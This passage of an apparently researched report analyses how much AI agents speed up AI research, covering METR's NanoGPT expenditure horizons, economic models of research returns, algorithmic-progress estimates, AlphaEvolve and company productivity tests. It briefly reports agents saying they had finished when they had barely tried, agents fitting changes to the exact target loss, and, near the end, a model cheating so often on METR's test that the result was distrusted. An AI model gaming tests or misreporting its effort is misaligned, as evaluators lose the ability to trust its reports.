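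The contest covers only the latest part of a longer fall in training time and cost. By one estimate that METR quotes, the time needed to train a GPT-2-sized model on fixed hardware fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 2.5-fold a year. Another estimate puts the fall in cost at only 75-fold. In both analyses, the number of calculations needed fell 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or roughly 30-fold over seven years. Most of the rest of the 700-fold gain came from performing calculations faster on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues offer the 700-fold figure as a simple measure of algorithmic efficiency, but they define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of training compute, and by that definition the gain would be much smaller.

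AI agents had contributed to four of the records by April 2026. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, but most of the recent human contributions weren't deep either. By August, agents had contributed to five records, and METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear acceleration in the contest. Progress had stalled for most of 2025 and then picked up in September, and METR thinks AI use that entrants didn't mention could partly explain the pickup.

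### More effort and greater ability

If an agent makes more progress than a person for $1,000, it might seem worth running ten times. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this may not work. They compare research to picking apples with a robot that is cheap and quick but can reach only the lower branches. People work more slowly but can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left on the tree is

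λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H).

Here λ is the share of apples the agent can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and r_H and r_A measure how quickly each finds the apples they can reach.

Suppose a training program has 100 possible improvements of equal value. People can find all of them, and the agent can find 30. Let r_H be 0.1 and r_A be 1 per $1,000 spent. The table also shows a better agent, which has the same r_A but can find 60.

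| Spending | Agent that can reach 30 | Agent that can reach 60 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19 | 38 | 10 |
| $2,000 | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| $4,000 | 29 | 59 | 33 |
| $8,000 | 30 | 60 | 55 |

Doubling the first agent's budget from $4,000 to $8,000 yields less than one extra improvement, while replacing that agent with the better one yields 29 more for the same $4,000.

The first agent and the people find the same number of improvements when about $3,400 is spent on each, but a laboratory should switch to people after spending only $1,350 on the agent, because the next dollar then buys more improvements if it is spent on people. By that point the agent has found 22 improvements, which would have cost about $2,510 with people, so the agent saves $1,160. An agent that worked twice as fast would save about $2,000, and one with twice the reach would save $5,500.

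In most growth models, better AI raises the rate of research for as long as people use it. In the apple-picking model, each new agent instead produces a burst of progress that ends once the agent has found all the improvements it can. Further progress then depends on people or on a better agent.

Cunningham and Shetty also consider what happens if the improvements help build the next agent. Suppose each extra point of reach exposes two improvements, and each improvement adds 0.4 points to the next agent's reach. One point then leads to 0.8, which leads to 0.64, and progress dies out. If each improvement adds 0.6 points, one point leads to 1.2 and progress accelerates. The outcome depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the current agent's reach, which nobody has measured.

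The model leaves out some ways people and agents help each other. A person's discovery can create new easy improvements for an agent to find, and an agent can speed up a person's work without finding anything itself. The model also doesn't account for the computing power needed for experiments.

### The expenditure horizon

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and people make equal progress. The agent does better than people on budgets below the horizon and worse on budgets above it. In the apple-picking example, the first agent's horizon is $3,400.

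To measure it, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up record 78 of the contest, which took 85.56 seconds. This budget covered the models' fees and the 32 GPUs on which they ran experiments. For people, METR used a cost of $2,500 per 1% speed-up. This leaves out their computing, but the two contributors had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, so including it would probably raise the cost by only about a tenth.

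Earlier trials had started from record 12, and the agents appeared to remember what people had done next. One agent wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". METR therefore moved the start to record 78 and checked that none of the models knew about later records. It also reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times, because training times vary by chance.

The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in these reruns, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, equivalent to about 22 hours of human work. Cunningham and Shetty had loosely estimated that agents could make a week's worth of progress on such problems, or a month's worth according to another passage. Part of the difference may be that other agents had already worked on the NanoGPT code and taken some of the easy gains.

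By the end of its run, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster, whereas people would have made it about 4% faster for $10,000. The agents spent 70% to 90% of their money on experiments, many of them probably unnecessary, but spending less on them wouldn't have lengthened the horizon much. A 1.5% gain is worth $3,750 of human work, so even if Opus 4.8 had cost nothing, its horizon could not have exceeded $3,750 without more improvements.

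METR's results only partly fit the apple-picking model. The two weakest AI models stopped improving early, as it predicts. The three newest that METR names were still improving after thousands of dollars of spending. Each doubling of spending added about as much as the last, so the return on each extra dollar was shrinking, but these models hadn't clearly reached a ceiling.

The horizons also depend heavily on the estimated cost of human progress:

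| Cost of a 1% speed-up by people | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR argues that the ranking of models is more reliable than the amounts, but even the ranking changes in the first row. Each model also had only one run, so some of the difference between them may be luck.

Some of the gains were of little use to anyone else. METR asked the contest's maintainer which changes would be acceptable, and the maintainer estimated that these accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes worked only because the agent had fitted them closely to the exact target loss. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs", but liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code.

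METR tested agents working alone, so the results don't measure how much they could help a person. The Decoder noted that the tests also excluded newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Once an agent does better than people at every budget, the agent and human curves no longer cross, so there is no finite horizon. METR (2026) suggests in *Metrics of Agent Ability* comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score instead, which still works when agents are always ahead.

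### Comparing people and agents over time

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, gave human experts and AI agents the same machine-learning research tasks with different amounts of time. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

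RE-Bench's cost comparison left out the price of experiments, which could favour either people or agents, depending on who needs more of them. METR did count the agents' experiments in the NanoGPT contest, and the same pattern appeared, with Opus 4.8 doing better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. After two years of progress, the crossover had moved but still existed, although the tasks were too different to show how far it had moved.

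Some newer comparisons use budgets too small to show where people overtake agents. An agent that is ahead of people after spending $20 could still be far behind them after $10,000. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave agents $10 for model fees and 12 hours per task, then doubled both limits, to $20 and 24 hours, for only the best run on each task.

Agents may also fail to use the time they have. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents given long research projects finished with more than half of their budget for model fees unspent. One tried and rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then stayed with one approach although it had 110 hours left. METR's system prompted agents to continue because they often said they had finished when they had barely tried. A poor score at a large budget can therefore mean either that an agent ran out of ideas or that it stopped looking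 for them.

People and agents also plan differently for short and long jobs. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that an agent's score after a given number of hours varied considerably with how much time it had been told it would have. An agent that expects a whole day may spend the first two hours exploring, and so score lower at that point than one that expects to stop then. METR took each model's results at every budget from a single long run, so it may have underestimated how much an agent could do with a small budget.

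### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy tried a similar experiment without human competitors, using nanochat, his open-source program for training small language models. In his system, autoresearch, an agent changed the training code, trained a model for about five minutes, and kept the change if the result improved. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 useful changes.

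The agent tested its changes on a 12-layer model, but the changes also worked on a 24-layer one. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the time needed to match the largest GPT-2 model on a set of 22 tests fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Checking the changes on the larger model was important because the best results from 700 noisy experiments will include some lucky ones. For example, the agent kept a new random seed, which changes the chance events in a training run without improving the method.

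At nanochat's price of $3 per GPU-hour, the experiment's two days on one GPU cost $144. The new code saves 0.22 hours on eight GPUs, or about $5.30 per training run, so it recovers the GPU cost after 28 runs. If the agent's fees brought the total to $500, it would take 95 runs.

People had recently found a bigger gain in the same program. Switching to a dataset that a contributor had discovered cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Nobody recorded how much work this took, and Karpathy had already tried several other datasets without success, so it isn't a fair comparison of effort. But it does show that large improvements remained that the agent's small code changes might never have reached.

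Some critics told Karpathy that autoresearch resembled AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically try out model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that an agent is far more powerful because it can write arbitrary code and learn from its earlier experiments. But the agents in a similar project, *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), mostly combined known techniques. Autoresearch improved a much smaller model than the one doing the research, so it didn't make the agent any better at finding the next improvement.

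### From small models to large ones

An improvement found on a small model can work on a very large one. Muon cut the NanoGPT training time by 21%. Developers later used it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the contest's model. But Muon was an unusually deep idea, and people came up with it. METR didn't test its agents' changes on larger models, and the contest's maintainer thought most of them would be "less useful for helping out on other models". RE-Bench scored solutions only on the original tasks. Autoresearch's gains held when the number of layers doubled, but both models were tiny by current standards.

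Even within nanochat, the best settings change with model size. Karpathy had used a 12-layer model to choose how much text the program processes per training step. A 26-layer model worked better with twice as much, which cut its training time by about 5%. An agent that tests only small models would keep a value that is wrong for larger ones.

An improvement can also work at full scale but have only a small effect. Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve agent had made one component of Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. The component must have taken about a twentieth of the training time. On a run that costs $100 million, a 1% saving would be worth $1 million.

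The compute needed for testing grows quickly with model size. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a 486-million-parameter model that takes about 45 GPU-hours to train on 8 billion tokens. Running 700 such experiments would take 31,500 GPU-hours, compared with fewer than 60 for 700 five-minute runs on one GPU. To avoid most of this computation, the researchers used another language model to predict the results of experiments. This makes more experiments feasible, but prediction errors can mislead the search.

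METR chose the NanoGPT contest partly because progress was steady, easy to score and cheap to check. It acknowledges that choosing tasks this way could make agents look more useful than they are in frontier research, where a company may have to spend millions of dollars on training to learn whether a new method works.

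## The historical record: what research effort has bought

The NanoGPT contest covers one task over two years. Economists have much longer records for farming, medicine and chip-making, and have used them to ask whether a researcher today produces as much progress as one did fifty years ago.

### Chips, crops and medicine

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, or growth per researcher. They calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of skilled workers, so that higher salaries alone don't count as more research. They measure growth as the yearly percentage improvement in something people want, such as crop yield per acre.

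For more than four decades from the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. By the end, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Research productivity had therefore halved about every ten years.

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research to raise those yields grew between threefold and more than 25-fold, depending on the crop and which research is counted. In medicine, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one and a half in 2006.

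*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses the same study's data on the whole American economy. Between 1948 and 2014, the effective number of researchers grew by 5.15% a year, or nearly 30-fold. Productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.41% a year, or about 2.5-fold. Bloom and colleagues put β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, at about 3.1. At that value, each time productivity doubles, the economy needs 8.6 times as many researchers to keep productivity growing at the same percentage rate.

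These declines already account for researchers' improvements to their own methods. Chip designers in 2014 had simulation software and much faster computers, which ran on chips that earlier designers had produced. This was a feedback loop of the kind Good described, but the difficulty of improving chips grew faster than the designers' productivity. A new method that doubled every designer's output would have offset about ten years of rising difficulty, after which the industry would again have needed more researchers every year.

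However, rising difficulty makes better methods more valuable. A tool that saves chip researchers 1% of their time now saves 18 times as much work as it would have in the early 1970s, because 18 times as many people can use it. It therefore breaks even sooner, even though progress per researcher keeps falling.

### Other readings of the decline

Research productivity would also fall if more researchers worked on the wrong things. A drug company may pay for a near-copy of a rival's medicine, and a university may reward publications that nobody uses. An improver that chose projects better might reverse part of such a decline. We can't tell from national totals how much of the decline comes from poor choice of projects and how much from problems getting harder.

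Bad measurement is another possibility. A cancer drug with milder side effects may save no extra years of life, so the work of developing it counts as research but adds nothing to the measured output. It is also hard to tell which research led to which result. Bloom and colleagues had to give up on studying the falling price of light, because it depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't build a data series that covered all of that research.

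Erdil and colleagues found that the American data are only weak evidence that researchers affect productivity. A standard test couldn't rule out an effect of zero (p = 0.13). The number of researchers and productivity rise together so steadily that 67 years of data are about as informative as three independent years for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of rising difficulty. The ratio of the two growth rates still holds because it is simple arithmetic, but the belief that research drove the growth has to rest on other evidence.

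Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether we should expect constant percentage growth, which is Bloom and colleagues' benchmark. Suppose a team of plant breeders adds two bushels per acre to the corn harvest every year. That is 4% growth when the yield is 50 bushels, but 1% when it is 200. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, the team's productivity has fallen by three quarters, though farmers still get the same two extra bushels. A farmer deciding whether to fund the team should count the bushels added. Percentages are the right measure for judging whether exponential growth can continue, which is why growth models use them.

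### Algorithms and solvers

The record is cleaner for software than for farming, because people can still run old programs. In 2021 Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson traced 113 families of algorithms through textbooks and research papers. A family is a set of methods for the same problem, such as sorting a list. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to change what people could use them for. For moderate-sized problems, between 30% and 43% of the families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

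A better algorithm often helps more on larger problems. A crude way to sort n items compares each with every other, which takes about n² steps, while a good method takes about n × log₂ n. With the same two programs, the good method is about 100 times faster on 1,000 items and about 50,000 times faster on a million.

Sherry and Thompson compared theoretical step counts, but for linear and integer programming, researchers have compared actual running times. A linear program chooses quantities, such as how much fuel to send to each depot, to minimise a cost within given limits. In an integer program, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as 1 if a van takes a road and 0 if it doesn't. To separate the gains from better solvers and faster computers, a researcher runs old and new solvers on the same computer, then runs the same solver on old and new computers.

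Robert Bixby, a co-founder of the company behind the CPLEX solver, made such comparisons for the years up to the mid-2000s. Thorsten Koch and colleagues made later ones in 2022:

| Type of problem | Period | Speed-up from software | Speed-up from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 3,300 times | 1,600 times |
| Linear (Koch) | About 2001–2020 | 9 times | 20 times |
| Integer (Koch) | About 2001–2020 | 50 times | 20 times |

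If the delivery firm's routing problem took 1,000 minutes in 2001, a new computer alone would cut that to 50 minutes, a new solver alone to 20, and both together to one. The firm gets most of this speedup without doing any research, since a solver company spreads the expense of that research over all its customers.

Software gains for linear programs slowed from about 66% a year in Bixby's period to 12% in Koch's. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different test problems. Both also understate progress on problems that the old solvers could never finish. Neither measured how much work the improvements took, so we can't tell whether ideas had become scarcer or fewer people were looking for them.

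### Inferring algorithmic progress in AI

Outsiders can't rerun the training programs that AI companies used three years ago, so they usually infer algorithmic progress indirectly. They collect the training compute, date and performance of many models, estimate how much of the improvement came from compute, and credit the rest to algorithms. That remainder also includes the effects of better data, new kinds of training and any mistakes about compute.

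Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this method to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring performance by how well each model predicts text. They estimated that efficiency doubled about every eight months, or grew almost threefold a year. They put the total gain at 22,000-fold, which over 11 years works out at a slightly lower 2.5-fold a year. Newer models tend to have both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The economist Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might shrink the total gain by about a factor of ten.

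Later estimates are higher. In December 2025, Ho and other colleagues combined many benchmarks into a single capability scale and found that the compute needed to reach a given level fell about sixfold a year. Ho's 2026 estimate is about tenfold a year.

The rise from three to ten may not mean that progress has sped up. Measures based on text prediction leave out the later stage of training, in which models learn by trial and reward, while benchmark scores include it. One estimate equates the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with a tenfold increase in training compute. If that gain arrived over two years, it would by itself raise a threefold yearly rate to a ninefold one, and the rate would drop back afterwards unless another such gain followed. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, which offsets part of the saving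 in training.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in the company's model capabilities in recent years, although compute remains essential. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated this compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, suggests that the largest Claude models may well have used more than 10^26 operations.

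If outsiders overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, their growth rates would still be right, because the factor would cancel out. But if they were right about a 2024 model and assumed twice the true compute for a 2026 model, they would underestimate efficiency growth by a factor of 2 over two years, or about 1.4 a year. An estimate of sixfold growth a year should then have been about 8.5-fold.

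### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual algorithms behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the improvements overlapped, and together they gave only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for better data and other improvements they hadn't tested raised the total to only about 76-fold.

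They then trained models of different sizes. Most language models before 2017 used a design called the LSTM, which the Transformer has since replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the trend continues, the gap is about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017 and more than 350-fold for those of 2023.

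The other improvement that grew with scale was a better way to divide training compute between model size and amount of text. In 2022 researchers showed that developers had been building models that were too large and training them on too little text. Correcting this made little difference in small runs but gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes supplied more than ten of the nearly 12 doublings in that total.

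These figures depend on a long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Ho and colleagues also looked for this effect in 2024, by letting the benefit of scale change over time in some versions of their statistical model, and found the effect negligible. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is more direct, because they changed one thing at a time, whereas compute and methods improved together in the historical data. But their results at small scale are much better supported than the 2023 figure.

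When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline algorithm. Suppose a company discovers nothing new but trains the same modern type of Transformer with more compute every year. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM on the same budget rises by about 63% a year. Relative to a plainer Transformer, it stays about twice as efficient, so the measured growth rate is zero.

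If training compute stopped growing, the 63% would fall to zero too. Compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so a pause would remove a large source of measured progress. It would also make some future improvements harder to find, because an algorithm that helps only in large runs can look useless in small ones. These gains are therefore weak evidence of what automated researchers could achieve on fixed hardware.

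Tom Davidson accepts this but thinks the effect on the return to research is small. His *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an invented example in which a new design saves almost nothing when first discovered but makes training four times as efficient after compute has grown 1,000-fold. Measuring the gain at the end would greatly overestimate what the discovery would have done on fixed hardware. But AI companies probably compare each model with one from a few months or a year earlier, which gives compute much less time to grow.

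The adjustment can still matter near the threshold for acceleration. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 operations, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it, a 3.3-fold gain. If the company instead runs the new algorithms on the 2025 budget of 10^25, the old algorithms need 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, a 2.5-fold gain. With research effort growing threefold a year, the return to research is 1.10 by the first calculation and 0.83 by the second. If AI did all the research, progress would speed up at 1.10 and slow down at 0.83. A company could make both calculations from its own records, and Davidson asks companies to publish the results.

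Kaplan's account is also relevant. If Anthropic's models improved greatly while their training compute hardly grew, scale can't explain much of the improvement. But this argument requires knowing how much compute each generation used, and a ceiling of 10^26 for most of them doesn't establish that.

### How much of it is data?

In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. The basic design of language models has changed fairly little since GPT-2, while developers have become much better at filtering web text and producing new training text. In September 2026 Patel and Han made a similar case about the first stage of training. Gundlach and colleagues found modest gains from design changes, which fits this view. So does a result from nanochat, where one new dataset saved more time than 700 experiments run by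 an agent.

Direct comparisons of datasets are less clear. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large 2024 study that reported a tenfold gain in efficiency from its own new dataset. Most of the older web datasets in that study were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. A tenfold gain is somewhat larger than the 7.9-fold total that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the improvements they tested in small models, but it is only about three of the 14 doublings in a 22,000-fold gain. Datasets are also hard to compare by loss, because a model's loss depends on the text used to test it.

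The cost of further gains depends on whether the earlier ones came from data or design. A better optimiser can speed up training on any subject, but a collection of accounting exercises mostly improves accounting, so a company that wants its model to know tax law has to pay for more exercises. If much of the recent progress came from buying such data, that spending should count as research effort, and leaving it out makes the return to research look too high.

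### The return to research in software

Computer chess offers some of the best data on this return. Stockfish is a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change in thousands of games and record the results. Erdil and colleagues converted its rating into efficiency, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling of speed. They measured effort by the number of tests that volunteers' computers completed each day.

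From 2013 to 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 2.4, but this shortcut works only once growth has settled down, because a young program with many easy improvements left will progress faster than its growth in effort can sustain. When Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to the full series, the return was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could still be slightly above 1.

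Most estimates for AI use the same shortcut and could be too high for the same reason, though a lag between research and results would bias them downward.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for the overall rate of progress, so they combined it with broad starting assumptions:

| Field | Middle estimate of the return | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
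| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, have the only range entirely above 1, but also the weakest data. Their rate of progress comes from a study that found software had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from the usual assumption that hardware doubles in speed every two years.

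The ranges don't include uncertainty about how to measure effort. Erdil and colleagues counted the people who published papers on each subject, and defining a subject differently can change the count a lot. In a new field, the number of specialists may grow several times as fast as the number of people in neighbouring fields whose ideas they use. If effort grew twice as fast as the author count, the true return is about half the estimate.

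Counting authors also omits the computing power used for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose a field's efficiency triples while its staff doubles and its research compute grows tenfold. Counting only staff gives a return of 1.6. With both inputs weighted as in the formula, effort grows 4.1-fold and the return is 0.8.

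## AI companies' records, productivity studies and forecasts

Few historical records include both the cost of a particular improvement and the savings it later brought. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that rewrites computer programs, allows a closer comparison because Google has measured several of the agent's improvements in daily use.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs. A fast Gemini model and a stronger one propose changes to them, and automatic tests score the results, as Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) explains. One of its first tasks was to improve Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processors are idle. Borg ranks the available machines by a scoring rule, and AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule. The technical paper, *AlphaEvolve*,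 gives the one it found:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processing power that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. A higher score is better, and the last two terms penalise a difference between c and m. Suppose a job needs four processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. A machine with eight processors and 32 gigabytes free scores −3, and the job would leave half of each free. A machine with five processors and 64 gigabytes free scores about −4.6, and the job would leave 48 gigabytes free but only one processor.

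Google's engineers developed the rule on a simulator, tested it on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't seen, and then measured its effect across all their data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle. By May 2025 it had been running for more than a year.

Google hasn't published the cost of the search. If it was $1 million, including the engineers' time, the rule would break even after about $143 million of computing. A company that spends $10 billion a year on computing would reach that total in about five days, while one that spends $1 million a year would take about 143 years.

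A cheaper search also makes small gains worthwhile, such as the 1% that AlphaEvolve cut from Gemini's training time. According to the paper, optimising a component of the training code used to take several months of engineering (weeks, according to the public announcement) and now takes days of automated experiments. If engineers needed 500 hours at $150 an hour, the work would cost $75,000, and a 1% saving would repay that only if the training cost at least $7.5 million. If the automated search costs $5,000, the training would need to cost only $500,000.

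AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so faster Gemini training also helps AlphaEvolve, but only slightly. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1% gain equals about three days of progress. AlphaEvolve also improves part of its procedure by rewriting the prompts for its language models. In a test on matrix multiplication, switching this off gave worse results for the same amount of computing.

AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's TPU chips, but this early success may have saved very little, because the software that handles a later stage of chip design independently found the same improvement.

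By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design TPUs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), work that had previously taken people months. Another change cut the data Google's Spanner database writes to storage per request by 20%.

Other companies now use AlphaEvolve. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. FM Logistic used it to improve its warehouse routes by 10.4%, saving over 15,000 kilometres a year. Google Cloud quotes the company as saying that the routes were already highly optimised. If the vehicles average ten kilometres an hour, and an hour of driver and vehicle costs $30, this saves about $45,000 a year. By comparison, the scheduling rule's 0.7% would be worth $70 million on a $10 billion computing bill.

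Google has published successes but not how many searches found nothing. If one search in ten succeeds, the savings from each success have to cover the cost of ten searches. The savings from the scheduling rule could easily do that, but those from FM Logistic's routes might not.

### More code and more computing

Google measured AlphaEvolve's gains in something it pays for. Most of the figures that AI companies publish about their own research measure activity instead.

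At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic considers the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines regardless of quality.

Claims about the share of code that AI writes can also be ambiguous. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* points out that the figure could mean that AI wrote 80% of the lines or that it had some part in 80% of the work. Under the second reading, if a programmer accepts one suggestion and writes the other 50 lines by hand, all of that code counts towards the 80%.

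More code can also come from work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic probably would not have had an engineer work on those errors for four years, so the fixes should be valued by the trouble they prevent rather than by four years of an engineer's pay.

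Someone then has to check the code. Suppose a change takes 80 minutes to write and 20 to review. If AI makes the writing eight times faster, the whole job takes 30 minutes instead of 100, so output rises only 3.3-fold. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. It now also has Claude read every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. O'Reilly reports that elsewhere the share of software builds that succeed has fallen to a five-year low of 70.8%, and that less of the code people produce reaches users.

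In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute that runs AI for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. The number of tokens its agents used grew about 22-fold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI acknowledged that these figures don't directly measure research progress.

A share can't exceed 100%, so one that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less. If it rose from 0.05% to 5%, for example, 95% of research compute still went to other things. Compute also costs money, like salaries, and a company can spend more on agents without getting more from each dollar. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but its available compute had also grown a lot, so agents may not be the main reason.

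A single job is easier to value. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July, ran the last stage of training for a smaller model called Luna. Most of the recipe came from Sol's own training, and Sol had to adapt and run it. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, said this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. That is about 160 hours, or $24,000 at $150 an hour. The saving is useful, but it doesn't imply that Sol could have designed the recipe.

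### Tests of research ability

AI companies have also tested how well their models do research. Anthropic gives each new model a test in which it must speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

Anthropic notes that the possible speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting program is. In the NanoGPT contest, where people had already spent two years removing inefficiencies, Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of only about 1.5%. Anthropic's test is good evidence that its models have improved, but a company whose training code is already well tuned can't expect close to a 52-fold gain.

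In another Anthropic experiment, agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. If the researchers worked 40 hours each at $150 an hour, their time cost $12,000, or about $520 per percentage point. The agents' compute cost about $190 per percentage point.

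That calculation omits the researchers' computing and the time people spent choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules. The agents' result also didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. The experiment therefore shows a large advantage on the test, but the score overstates the practical value of each point.

Research also requires decisions about what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher chose a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed each model only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025.

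Since Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, a model could win most of them without having better judgement overall. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose a fraction s of all decisions resemble the first group and the rest resemble the second. The model then wins

0.64s + 0.20(1 − s)

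of the time, which is more than half only if s is above 68%. Researchers would have to take a wrong turn at two decisions out of three, which seems unlikely. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models faced the same moments. And a model with worse judgement on average can still be worth consulting if comparing its suggestion with one's own takes much less time than a detour.

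At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what researchers' agents produced in August 2026. People had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test on 41 real bugs from the company's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than earlier models but solved only some of the difficult bugs. In another test, models had to plan and run the final stage of training for small models, and they often relied on a narrow set of strategies. OpenAI concluded that no GPT-5.6 model had reached its High threshold for self-improvement. METR also judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this judgement on other evidence because Sol cheated so often on its test of task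 length that it didn't trust the result.

### Trials and surveys

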